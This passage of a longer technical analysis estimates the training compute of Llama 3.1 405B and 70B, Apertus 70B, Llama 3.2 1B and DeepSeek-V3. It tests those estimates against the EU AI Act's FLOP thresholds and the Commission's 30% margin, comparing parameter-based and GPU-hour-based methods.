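This would be about 6% of the pre-training total. The real figure is almost certainly much lower, because the average example had fewer than 850 tokens and a 16-million-token step would have needed about 19,000 examples. Preference training probably added little compute too. Erben and colleagues estimated that it took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP when another team fine-tuned this model to make Tülu 405B.

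Meta also had its models write example answers, typically 10 to 30 for each prompt, and kept the best one. Its fine-tuning data included over 25 million synthetic examples. If the 405B model wrote 30 answers of 310 tokens, the average length, for each of 25 million examples, the compute was

25 × 10^6 × 30 × 310 × 2 × 405 × 10^9 ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP

That is 0.5% of the total, but it could account for a larger share of the GPU-hours because chips often run far below peak speed when generating text. At 5% utilisation, it would have taken about 1.1 million GPU-hours.

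The EU's cumulative total includes fine-tuning and the generation of any synthetic data that isn't public, so it should be slightly higher than the pre-training figure. Meta could presumably calculate how much higher from its logs. The best estimate from the public documents is about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, with an uncertainty of perhaps 10%.

### Within the margin, with little to spare

The estimates from measured data range from 3.79 × 10^25 to 4.72 × 10^25, a spread of 1.25. Assuming utilisation of 30% and 50% gives a spread of 1.67. Both are below 1.86, the largest spread at which two estimates can both be within the EU's 30% margin.

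All seven estimates in the table are within the margin if the true value is between

0.7 × 5.49 × 10^25 ≈ 3.84 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 3.29 × 10^25 ≈ 4.28 × 10^25

The best estimate of about 4 × 10^25 is inside this range, but the simple formula's 3.79 × 10^25 is just below it. If the formula's figure were exactly right, an estimate based on the Commission's assumed 50% would be slightly too high to comply. Including attention in the formula brings that estimate within the margin.

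An outsider who had only the GPU-hours could reasonably have assumed 50% utilisation (MFU). In short tests on 576 H100s, NVIDIA trained the same model at an MFU of 55%, or 50% using the usual count of 6 operations per parameter per token. Meta's real run used up to 28 times as many chips and had lower utilisation. Meta measured its utilisation, so it would have no good reason to use either assumed value.

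These differences do not affect the model's legal class. The hardware-based estimate would fall to 10^25 only if average utilisation were 9.1%, less than a quarter of the lowest MFU that Meta reports, and would reach 10^26 only if it were 91%.

### Mistaking busy time for utilisation

The European Commission doesn't define "GPU utilisation", so a developer could misread it as the share of time its chips were busy and get a figure above 91%. Meta hasn't published that share, but it was probably high, since useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time.

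| Share of time busy | Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.098 × 10^26 × 0.90 | 0.99 × 10^26 |
| 95% | 1.098 × 10^26 × 0.95 | 1.04 × 10^26 |
| 100% | 1.098 × 10^26 × 1.00 | 1.10 × 10^26 |

With a busy share of 95%, Llama 3.1 405B would appear to exceed the California and New York thresholds. Its EU classification would stay the same, because the model is above the EU threshold of 10^25 either way.

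The calculation is wrong because it treats a busy chip as one running at peak speed. The 95% row is right only if each chip averaged about 940 trillion FLOP/s over all the hours, but Meta measured 380 to 430 trillion while training was running.

The figure of 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP is also inconsistent with the number of training tokens. At 2.43 × 10^12 FLOP per token, it would be enough to train on about 43 trillion tokens, but Meta used 15.6 trillion. It is 2.75 times the architecture-based estimate, so the two can't both be within the 30% margin, and a developer that compared them would notice the mistake immediately.

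## Llama 3.1 70B and Apertus 70B: estimates on both sides of 10^25

Llama 3.1 70B is the middle-sized of three models Meta released in July 2024. Estimates of its training compute run from 6.4 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, so whether it appears to exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold depends on the method used. The real total was probably around 7 × 10^24. There is much less room for disagreement about Apertus 70B, a Swiss model of almost the same size trained on about as much text, because its developers published their training speed and operation count.

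### The estimates for Llama 3.1 70B

Meta's model card gives "15T+" training tokens and 7.0 million GPU-hours on H100s. The exact parameter count follows from the dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*:

- attention tables, per layer: 2 × 8,192 × 8,192 + 2 × 8,192 × 1,024 ≈ 151 million
- the other tables, per layer: 3 × 8,192 × 28,672 ≈ 705 million
- all 80 layers: about 68.5 billion
- input and output tables: 2 × 128,000 × 8,192 ≈ 2.1 billion

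That makes about 70.6 billion parameters, all of them active. At peak speed, the chips would have performed

7.0 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 2.492 × 10^25 FLOP

| Estimate | Calculation | Result (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 6 × 70.6 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 | 6.35 × 10^24 | No |
| GPU-hours at 30% | 2.492 × 10^25 × 0.30 | 7.48 × 10^24 | No |
| GPU-hours at 38% | 2.492 × 10^25 × 0.38 | 9.47 × 10^24 | No |
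| GPU-hours at 40% | 2.492 × 10^25 × 0.40 | 9.97 × 10^24 | No |
| GPU-hours at 41% | 2.492 × 10^25 × 0.41 | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes |
| GPU-hours at 43% | 2.492 × 10^25 × 0.43 | 1.07 × 10^25 | Yes |
| GPU-hours at 50% | 2.492 × 10^25 × 0.50 | 1.25 × 10^25 | Yes |

The hardware-based estimate for Llama 3.1 70B crosses the 10^25 threshold at a utilisation of 40.1%. Meta measured 38% to 43% on the 405B model. That is an obvious range to use for the 70B as well, since Meta used the same type of chip and says the training recipes were similar, but it gives estimates on both sides of the threshold.

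At 40% utilization, rounding can determine which side of 10^25 the estimate falls on. "7.0 million" could mean 6.95 to 7.05 million GPU-hours, which moves the utilization needed to reach the threshold between 40.4% and 39.8%. An estimate of 9.97 × 10^24 is below the threshold, but it becomes 1.0 × 10^25 when rounded to the two significant figures the Commission asks for in a notification.

### When both estimates can be within the margin

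Two estimates can both fall within the EU's 30% margin only if the higher is at most 1.86 times the lower. The table compares the hardware-based estimates with the simple formula's estimate of 6.35 × 10^24.

| Assumed utilisation | Spread | Both are within 30% if the true total is |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.57 | 6.98 to 8.26 × 10^24 |
| 41% | 1.61 | 7.15 to 8.26 × 10^24 |
| 43% | 1.69 | 7.50 to 8.26 × 10^24 |
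| 50% | 1.96 | impossible |

The Commission's assumption of 50% is therefore inconsistent with the simple formula. Any estimate above 10^25 is within the margin only if the true total exceeds 7 × 10^24. The simple formula puts Llama 3.1 70B below that, but it leaves out attention.

Attention accounts for a larger share of compute here than in the 405B model, which is twice as wide. With inputs of 8,192 tokens, it adds 6 × 80 × 8,192 × 8,192 ≈ 3.2 × 10^10 FLOP per token, or 7.6%, which raises the estimate to 6.84 × 10^24. With inputs of 131,072 tokens, it adds 5.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, more than the rest of the model uses.

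Meta trained the 405B model on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 800 billion of them in long inputs. If the 70B had exactly the same diet and every long input had the full length, its pre-training took

- parameters: 6 × 70.6 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 6.61 × 10^24 FLOP
- attention, short inputs: 14.8 × 10^12 × 3.2 × 10^10 ≈ 0.48 × 10^24 FLOP
- attention, long inputs: 0.8 × 10^12 × 5.2 × 10^11 ≈ 0.41 × 10^24 FLOP

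The sum is 7.50 × 10^24. This is on the high side, for the same reasons as the 405B's figure.

The EU's cumulative total also includes compute for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data. Fine-tuning the 70B on about 860 billion tokens, the same generous allowance used for the 405B model, would add 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If Meta reused synthetic answers written by the larger model, generating them might add another 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. With every assumption set high, the total is about 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

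So the true total was probably between 6.8 and 8.1 × 10^24, and more likely in the lower half of that range. Suppose it was 7.3 × 10^24. The simple formula's 6.35 × 10^24 is then 13% too low and the 41% estimate of 1.02 × 10^25 is 40% too high, and both satisfy the margin:

- 7.3 / 6.35 ≈ 1.15, below the limit of 1.3
- 7.3 / 10.2 ≈ 0.72, above the limit of 0.7

Two estimates on opposite sides of the threshold can therefore both be accurate enough for the Commission. The higher one is still wrong about the threshold, because nothing Meta has published points to a total above 10^25. By the simple formula, Meta would have needed 23.6 trillion tokens to reach 10^25. If the difference came from fine-tuning, Meta would have had to fine-tune on 8.6 trillion tokens, ten times the generous allowance above. Epoch AI also lists the closely related Llama 3 70B among models known to have used just under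 10^25 FLOP.

An outsider who knew only the GPU-hours could defend the 41% estimate. The token count on the same model card makes the estimate much harder to defend, because that count describes this model and the 41% comes from another one.

### Where the extra GPU-hours went

The simple formula implies an average utilisation of 6.35 × 10^24 / 2.492 × 10^25 ≈ 25.5%. At 41%, the chips would have finished the same work in 4.35 million GPU-hours, leaving 2.65 million hours, or 38% of the total, unexplained.

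Meta's model card lists 700-watt H100s for all three models, so a slower chip isn't the reason. The network probably isn't either. Meta used a different type for the smaller models than for the 405B, but says it tuned both to perform equally well.

Models of this size can be trained more efficiently. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates an MFU of 49% for Meta's first 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which was trained on 2,048 A100s. The A100 is slower, and so easier to keep supplied with data, but the drop from 49% to 25.5% is large.

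The compute used for attention explains part of the gap. With the high pre-training figure of 7.50 × 10^24 FLOP, average utilisation rises to 30%, and the work would take 5.14 million GPU-hours at 41% utilisation. It would take 5.7 million if useful training filled 90% of the time, the lowest share consistent with what Meta reports for the 405B model. That still leaves about 1.3 million GPU-hours unexplained.

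Comparing the three Llama 3.1 models gives a better clue. The table includes the compute used for attention and assumes that all three models had the 405B's token count and input lengths.

| Model | GPU-hours (millions) | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Average utilisation | Hours beyond those needed at 41% (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1.46 | 0.93 × 10^24 | 18% | 0.8 |
| 70B | 7.0 | 7.5 × 10^24 | 30% | 1.9 |
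| 405B | 30.84 | 40.7 × 10^24 | 37% | 3.0 |

The average falls as the models get smaller. Meta may have run the small models less efficiently, perhaps because it put most of its tuning effort into the largest one. Or the hours may include work that doesn't grow much with model size, such as test runs or evaluations. The last column fits the second explanation somewhat better, since the 405B has 50 times as many parameters as the 8B but less than four times as many excess hours.

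Meta's description of the GPU-hours fits either explanation. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B*, a copy of Meta's model card, states that fine-tuning, annotation and evaluation also ran on Meta's production infrastructure. The total could plausibly include those hours, but the card doesn't establish that it does.

At 41% utilisation and with 8,192-token inputs, each chip would process about 890 tokens per second, but spreading 15 trillion tokens over all 7.0 million GPU-hours gives an average of only 595. Meta's logs of the training speed would distinguish between two explanations for this gap. If the logged speed is near 890, about a third of the hours went on something other than processing the pre-training data. If it is about 600, the run itself was slow. A breakdown of the hours by stage would also show which explanation is right.

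Whether the run was slow or the 7.0 million hours included extra work hardly matters for the compute total, because the number of tokens is the same in both cases. A slow run would make 41% the wrong utilisation, while extra work would make 7.0 million the wrong number of hours to multiply it by.

### Apertus 70B

Apertus comes from the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research programme led by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, which says it developed the model with the AI Act's transparency obligations in mind. The team released it in September 2025, along with its training code and data recipes. The technical report, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, contains nearly everything an estimate needs:

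- Training tokens: 15 trillion, mainly in inputs of 4,096 tokens
- Chips: 2,048 GH200s at first, later 4,096
- GPU time: around 6 million GPU-hours
- Training speed: 723 tokens per second per GPU, with 4,096 GPUs
- Number format: 16-bit
- The developers' own total for pre-training: 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP

The published dimensions of Apertus 70B give 70.6 billion parameters, all active. Its 80 layers have exactly as many parameters as those of Llama 3.1 70B, although the two teams arranged those parameters differently. The simple formula therefore gives the same 6.35 × 10^24 FLOP for both models.

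Hernández-Cano and colleagues didn't use that formula. They printed a short script that adds up the operations in each part of the model. For one token in the forward pass, it counts

- tables in the layers: 2 × 68.45 × 10^9 ≈ 1.369 × 10^11 FLOP
- attention: 80 × 4 × 4,096 × 8,192 ≈ 0.107 × 10^11 FLOP
- output table: 2 × 131,072 × 8,192 ≈ 0.021 × 10^11 FLOP
- minor operations: less than 0.001 × 10^11 FLOP

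The sum is about 1.499 × 10^11. Multiplying it by 3 to include the backward pass, then by 15 trillion tokens, reproduces the published 6.74 × 10^24.

That figure is slightly high because the script, like NVIDIA's count for the 405B model, includes attention to later text. Leaving that out lowers the total to 6.50 × 10^24. But the script uses an input length of 4,096 tokens throughout, and the team later trained the model on inputs of up to 65,536 tokens. Every 100 billion tokens at that length would add about 1%.

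### Utilisation and hours in the Apertus run

The performance figures for Apertus give the speed in tokens per second, not the utilisation, but one follows from the other. The GPU in a GH200 is of the same generation as the H100 and has practically the same peak speed, so

MFU = 723 × 6 × 70.6 × 10^9 / (989 × 10^12) ≈ 31%

With the script's larger operation count, the MFU is 33%. Both figures are well below the 41% that Meta measured on a model almost six times as large. One reason is that in the developers' scaling tests, each GPU ran only about 80% as fast with 4,096 GPUs as with 32. An estimate based on the MFU of the smallest set-up, nearly 39%, would have been a quarter too high.

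At 723 tokens per second per GPU, training on 15 trillion tokens takes 5.76 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 6 million. The developers call the reported number an underestimate because it leaves out loading the model, early performance problems, failures and downtime. It is too low as a measure of the project's total GPU use, but almost ideal for estimating training compute, because it covers little besides the time when the chips were training.

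The hours it leaves out could be substantial. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that other users' jobs slowed down the supercomputer's shared storage, and that a bug in the operating system frequently crashed nodes during long runs. A fault in a software library also made large jobs almost certain to fail at start-up. These problems kept chips occupied while they did little or no training.

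Discarded training has a similar effect. While training the smaller Apertus 8B, the team switched to 8-bit numbers for about 300 billion tokens, saw the model's errors increase, and went back to an earlier version. Processing those tokens used compute, but they aren't included in the 15 trillion tokens counted for the finished model.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also estimate that repeating the 70B run would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads, or 90 × 24 × 4,096 ≈ 8.85 million GPU-hours. Although this is a planning figure rather than a record, it illustrates the effect of basing an estimate on the hours for which chips are reserved.

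| Utilisation | With 6.0 million GPU-hours (FLOP) | With 8.85 million GPU-hours (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, assumed | 6.41 × 10^24 | 9.45 × 10^24 |
| 31%, from the speed | 6.62 × 10^24 | 9.77 × 10^24 |
| 33%, from the speed and the script | 7.05 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| 40%, assumed | 8.54 × 10^24 | 1.26 × 10^25 |
| 43%, assumed | 9.19 × 10^24 | 1.35 × 10^25 |
| 50%, assumed | 1.07 × 10^25 | 1.58 × 10^25 |

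The 33% row uses only inputs from the developers, yet its result for 8.85 million hours is above the EU threshold. It mistakenly applies the speed of uninterrupted training to hours that include interruptions. The simple formula gives an average utilisation of only about 20% over those hours.

### What the fuller disclosure settles

Given the published figures, a compliant estimate for Apertus cannot exceed 10^25. If the developers' figure of 6.74 × 10^24 is exactly right, the highest estimate within the 30% margin is 6.74 × 10^24 / 0.7 ≈ 9.6 × 10^24. Someone who knew only the 6 million GPU-hours and assumed the Commission's 50% utilization would get an estimate above 10^25, but the published training speed shows that 50% is far too high.

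The same isn't true of Llama 3.1 70B, though the two models are very similar. Most of the difference in their true totals probably comes from Meta's longer inputs. A compliant overestimate can reach 10^25 once the true total is 7 × 10^24. Apertus is about 4% below that level, and Llama may be slightly above it. If Meta published the 70B's training speed and the number of tokens it processed at each input length, outsiders could probably work out in a few minutes whether it is.

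Disclosure like this takes a developer little effort. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) notes that providers must keep records of how they estimated compute. The Apertus script, which fits on one page, is such a record.

The Swiss model has since moved closer to the threshold. Apertus 1.5, released in 2026, continues the training of the original models, and the 70B version adds 2 trillion tokens, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*. The EU's cumulative total carries over the compute of the original model, so the new total is roughly

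6.74 × 10^24 + 6 × 70.6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* reports that the new models handle up to 262,144 tokens, and training on long inputs could push the compute somewhat higher. For training compute of 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the margin allows estimates of up to 1.08 × 10^25, so two compliant estimates could now place Apertus 70B on opposite sides of the threshold too. By the simple formula, the model would need nearly 6 trillion more training tokens to actually exceed 10^25.

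## Llama 3.2 1B: a tenfold gap in the Commission's own example

In a worked example, the European Commission's guidelines estimate that "Model H", a language model with 1 billion parameters, took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, well above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Model H is probably Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The Commission's other method for estimating compute, applied to Meta's published parameter and token counts for that model, gives 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about a tenth as much and below the threshold.

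### Identifying Model H

The European Commission doesn't name its examples, so the identification is an inference. It rests on a comparison with the model card, Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*:

| | Model H | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Language model | Language model |
| Parameters | 1 billion | 1.23 billion, sold as "1B" |
| GPU time | 370,000 GPU-hours | 370,000 GPU-hours |
| Chip | H100, 80 GB | H100, 80 GB |

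The Commission also says it chose widely used models and took Model H's GPU-hours from a model card. Another model could share all these details, but that is unlikely.

### The two formulas

At peak speed, the chips would have performed

370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.317 × 10^24 FLOP

The Commission assumes 50% utilisation. Meta gives the training data as "up to 9T tokens", which is all the other formula needs.

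| Estimate | Calculation | Result (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 | 0.66 × 10^23 | No |
| The same, with attention | 8.99 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 | 0.81 × 10^23 | No |
| GPU-hours at 20% | 1.317 × 10^24 × 0.20 | 2.63 × 10^23 | Yes |
| GPU-hours at 30% | 1.317 × 10^24 × 0.30 | 3.95 × 10^23 | Yes |
| GPU-hours at 50% | 1.317 × 10^24 × 0.50 | 6.59 × 10^23 | Yes |

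The highest figure is 9.9 times the lowest, far above the 1.86 limit, so at least one of the two falls outside the EU's 30% margin.

The simple formula implies an average utilisation of 5.0%. The hardware-based estimate crosses the threshold at 7.6%, and the utilisation values commonly assumed are all far higher. An outsider who had only the GPU-hours would therefore put the model over the threshold, even with a cautious assumption about utilisation.

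Attention matters more in Llama 3.2 1B than in the larger Llama models because the 1B model's 16 layers are only 2,048 wide. If Meta used inputs of 8,192 tokens, as it did for most of the Llama 3.1 405B run, attention added 6 × 16 × 8,192 × 2,048 ≈ 1.6 × 10^9 FLOP per token, or 22%. Including this narrows the spread to a factor of 8.1, but the total is still about a fifth below the threshold.

The 50% estimate is the one that isn't defensible, because by the simple formula the model would have had to process about 89 trillion tokens, ten times the maximum on the same model card. The Commission had the token count and doesn't explain why it used the GPU-hours instead.

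### Why the run took so many GPU-hours

Small models tend to use large chips poorly because their matrices are small, so the chip spends more of its time moving data instead of multiplying. The decline in utilisation across the three Llama 3.1 models continues in the two Llama 3.2 models. The utilisation figures below use the simple formula, which leaves out attention.

| Model | GPU-hours | Tokens per second per GPU | Implied utilisation |
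|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 370,000 | 6,760 | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 460,000 | 5,430 | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 2,850 | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 595 | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 140 | 34.5% |

Size probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini has 3.8 billion parameters, only slightly more than Llama 3.2 3B, and Microsoft also trained it on H100s. According to NVIDIA's *Small and Mighty*, training it on 3.3 trillion tokens took 512 chips seven days. That is 25% utilisation, more than twice the figure for Llama 3.2 3B.

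The two Llama 3.2 models offer a better clue. The 3B has 2.6 times as many parameters as the 1B but took only 24% more GPU-hours. If both processed 9 trillion tokens, the difference between them is

- extra compute: 6 × (3.21 − 1.23) × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 ≈ 1.07 × 10^23 FLOP
- extra time: 90,000 GPU-hours, or 3.20 × 10^23 FLOP at peak speed

The extra work therefore ran at about 33% utilisation, which is normal. A straight line through the two models implies about 314,000 GPU-hours that don't depend on model size. Two points are weak evidence for a line, but they suggest that most of the 1B's GPU time went on something other than the arithmetic in the formula. That time may have gone on waiting for data to reach the chips, or on trial runs that Meta included in the total.

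Fine-tuning takes too little compute to explain the gap. Meta lists 1,300 GPU-hours for making a compressed version of the 1B model, which involved one more full round of fine-tuning and a second, lighter round. Ten times that would be 13,000 GPU-hours, less than 4% of the total.

Some developers have measured low utilisation in small runs. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, trained on A100s. Average MFU was 21% in pre-training, 14% when the developers lengthened the inputs and 8% in a later stage on curated data. The paper reports that MFU stayed well below 10% in the final stages, where the model had to generate text and the batches were small. An average of 5% for an entire run would therefore be unusually low, but not absurd.

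### The inherited weights

Llama 3.2 1B didn't start from random parameters. In Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company describes making it by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing parts of the larger model and keeping the rest. Meta did this in a single step, so the pruning itself probably took almost no compute. Training the 8B model in the first place took much more:

6 × 8 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

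Adding the 8B's training compute to the 1B's own gives 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP, far above the threshold. The Commission's 6.5 × 10^23 would then be within 30% of the total, but only by coincidence, because it is based on 370,000 GPU-hours that don't include the 1.46 million Meta lists for the 8B.

The Commission does not provide for counting only part of the 8B's training compute, in proportion to the parameters kept in the 1B. That part would be about 15%, or 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still enough to cross the threshold without any further training.

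The compute used to train reused weights counts towards the cumulative total, but the 10^23 threshold covers only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". Read naturally, this excludes the compute used to train the 8B, because those updates were made to a different model.

That reading is open to dispute because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from its own large pre-training run as a stage of the same model. Meta made both models, so the 1B could be a late stage of the 8B, in which case the 8B's updates would count. But the Commission defines a large pre-training run as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds general capabilities. The 1B's training on up to 9 trillion tokens seems to meet that definition, which would give the 1B its own lifecycle. The guidelines don't settle the question, and counting the 8B's updates would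 add more than ten times the 1B's own training compute to the estimate.

### The teachers' outputs

After pruning, Meta used distillation to recover the lost performance. Ordinary training uses only the token that actually came next. Meta also used the scores (logits) that two larger "teacher" models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, assigned to the possible next tokens.

Meta lists 86,000 GPU-hours for generating them, combined for the 1B and 3B models. Meta's total of 916,000 GPU-hours is the sum of 370,000, 460,000 and 86,000, so the 370,000 does not include this time. At peak speed, 86,000 GPU-hours amount to 3.06 × 10^23 FLOP.

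That is too little for both teachers to have read all the training data. With 2 FLOP per parameter per token, reading 9 trillion tokens takes

- the 8B: 2 × 8 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP
- the 70B: 2 × 70.6 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The 70B model alone would have needed four times the computation the chips could do at full speed with 16-bit numbers, so Meta must have used that model's outputs for only part of the data, at most about 2.2 trillion tokens.

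Generating the logits took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation. If half of that is attributed to the 1B model, its total rises from 0.66 × 10^23 to 1.27 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Even if the compute behind the inherited weights is excluded, the model can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on whether running the teacher models counts.

The teacher's forward pass probably doesn't count under the Commission's rule because, like generating synthetic data, it changes no parameters in the student. The word "directly" is the weak point in this reading. The student's own forward pass doesn't change any parameters either, but developers count it because the update depends on it, and the update depends on the teacher's scores in the same way. A developer that ran the teacher alongside the student, instead of generating the scores beforehand, would have trouble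 explaining why only the student's forward pass counts.

The last column of the table shows what the Commission would include if Meta had to check the model against the 10^25 threshold.

| Component | Compute (FLOP) | Counts towards 10^23? | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1B's pre-training, simple formula | 0.66 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| Attention in that run | 0.14 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
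| Running the teachers, for both students | about 1.2 × 10^23 | Probably not | Yes, unless the outputs are public |
| Original training of the 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | Probably not | Yes, as inherited weights |
| Original training of the 70B | 63.5 × 10^23 | No | No, as a distillation parent |

The 8B is both a teacher for the 1B and the source of its weights. Its training compute would be exempt from the cumulative total if it were only a teacher, but it counts because the 1B's weights came from it. The items that count towards the 10^25 threshold add up to about 9 × 10^23, less than a tenth of it, so the only doubt is whether the model reaches the lower threshold.

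### Model A by the other method

The Commission's Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The Commission used the architecture-based formula for it and got 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which makes it the only example clearly below the threshold. The figures match Phi-3 Mini, whose model card, in the copy hosted by Replicate, also lists 512 H100s and seven days of training. This identification is an inference too, but it makes it possible to try the Commission's other method:

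- GPU time: 512 × 7 × 24 ≈ 86,000 GPU-hours
- at peak speed: 86,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 3.06 × 10^23 FLOP
- at 50% utilisation: 1.53 × 10^23 FLOP

| Model | 6 × parameters × tokens | GPU-hours at 50% | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.75 × 10^23 | 1.53 × 10^23 | 2.0 |
| Model H | 0.66 × 10^23 | 6.59 × 10^23 | 9.9 |

Both models are below the threshold by one method and above it by the other. The Commission used the method that gives the low figure for Model A and the one that gives the high figure for Model H. As a result, Model H appears in its list to have taken almost nine times as much compute as Model A, although by the simple formula it took about 12% less.

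### What this does to the threshold

The Commission says developers typically use roughly 10^23 FLOP to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, and cites the eight examples as support. Model H has the highest figure of the eight but would have the lowest if the simple formula were used.

The median of the list falls only slightly, from about 1.55 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^23. The simple formula still gives 1.3 × 10^23 or more for five language models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. So 10^23 remains a reasonable round number for small commercial models.

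The support is weaker at exactly one billion parameters, because no model of that size on the list is reliably above the threshold. The only two are Models B and H, whose compute the Commission estimated from GPU-hours, assuming 50% utilisation. Model H is below the threshold based on its token count, and Model B is above it only if its utilisation was nearly as high as the Commission assumes.

Mixing methods also makes the list a misleading guide for developers. A developer comparing its own model with these examples could get a very different impression depending on which row's method it copied. The Commission could have avoided this by using one method for all the language models, since Meta published the token count needed for Model H.

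The Commission proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP in its consultation, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The Commission later raised the threshold and dropped several examples below 10^23, on the grounds that non-commercial groups had trained those models purely for research. Llama 3.2 1B is above 10^22 by either method, so the tenfold gap became relevant only when the Commission raised the threshold.

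### Near the threshold in practice

The Commission treats the 10^23 FLOP threshold as an indicative criterion. In exceptional cases, a model below it can still count as general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks. Under a recital to the AI Act, models with at least a billion parameters that were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision should also be considered to display significant generality. Llama 3.2 1B has 1.23 billion parameters, so Meta would struggle to rely on the compute figure alone to claim an exemption. Meta has until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

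Engineering Group, the company behind EngGPT2, didn't try to rely on it. Ciarfaglia and colleagues multiplied the GPU-hours in each stage by the MFU measured there and got 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. They still classify the model as general-purpose, and compare its compute only with the 10^25 threshold. At the Commission's assumed 50%, its roughly 250,000 A100 hours would have given

250,000 × 3,600 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.50 ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP

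That is 2.5 times the figure based on measurements, and on the other side of the 10^23 threshold.

Stock utilization values can also make estimates too low. *Thomson* (2026), a report on two models trained on NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, puts the larger model at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times the estimate from an assumed 30% utilization. The smaller model took 35,000 GPU-hours, and its total comes to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The report's totals imply a peak speed of about 2.24 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, so assuming 30% utilization would put the smaller model at 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below 10^23.

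The higher figures for the Thomson models depend partly on a utilisation of 85% in one training stage, well above the usual MFU of 20% to 60%. If the 85% is actually the share of time the chips were busy, the published totals are too high, and the 30% estimate could be more accurate.

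## DeepSeek-V3: number formats, attention and inactive parameters

DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts language model, so each token uses only a small fraction of its parameters. Training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's 10^25 threshold. Estimates based on DeepSeek's own measurements range from 3.3 × 10^24 to 4.1 × 10^24, but calculating from GPU-hours and an assumed utilisation could give 9.9 × 10^24, and using the full parameter count in the standard formula gives 6.0 × 10^25.

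### What DeepSeek disclosed

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) describes the model and its training run. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek engineers, adds the operation count and the training speed.

- Parameters: 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active
- Training tokens: 14.8 trillion, in inputs of up to 4,096 tokens
- Chips: 2,048 H800s
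- GPU time: 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for training on longer inputs and 5,000 for fine-tuning, 2.788 million in all
- Operations: about 250 billion FLOP per token
- Speed: 385 or 432 trillion FLOP/s per chip, depending on how much of the attention calculation one counts
- Number formats: 8-bit for most matrix multiplications, 16-bit or higher for the rest

The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which NVIDIA made to comply with export rules. Its peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 989 trillion FLOP/s, the same as the H100's. Zhao and colleagues give 385 trillion FLOP/s as 38.94% of the peak, which confirms this figure.

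### Estimates from measured data

The speeds come from pre-training, so they belong with the pre-training hours.

| Estimate | Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 | 3.29 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek's operations per token | 250 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 | 3.70 × 10^24 |
| GPU-hours at 385 trillion FLOP/s | 2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 385 × 10^12 | 3.69 × 10^24 |
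| GPU-hours at 432 trillion FLOP/s | 2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 432 × 10^12 | 4.14 × 10^24 |

The second and third rows agree to within 0.3%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, which gives exactly 2,664,000 GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. In Zhao and colleagues' speed test, the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.25 days, or 2.667 million GPU-hours.

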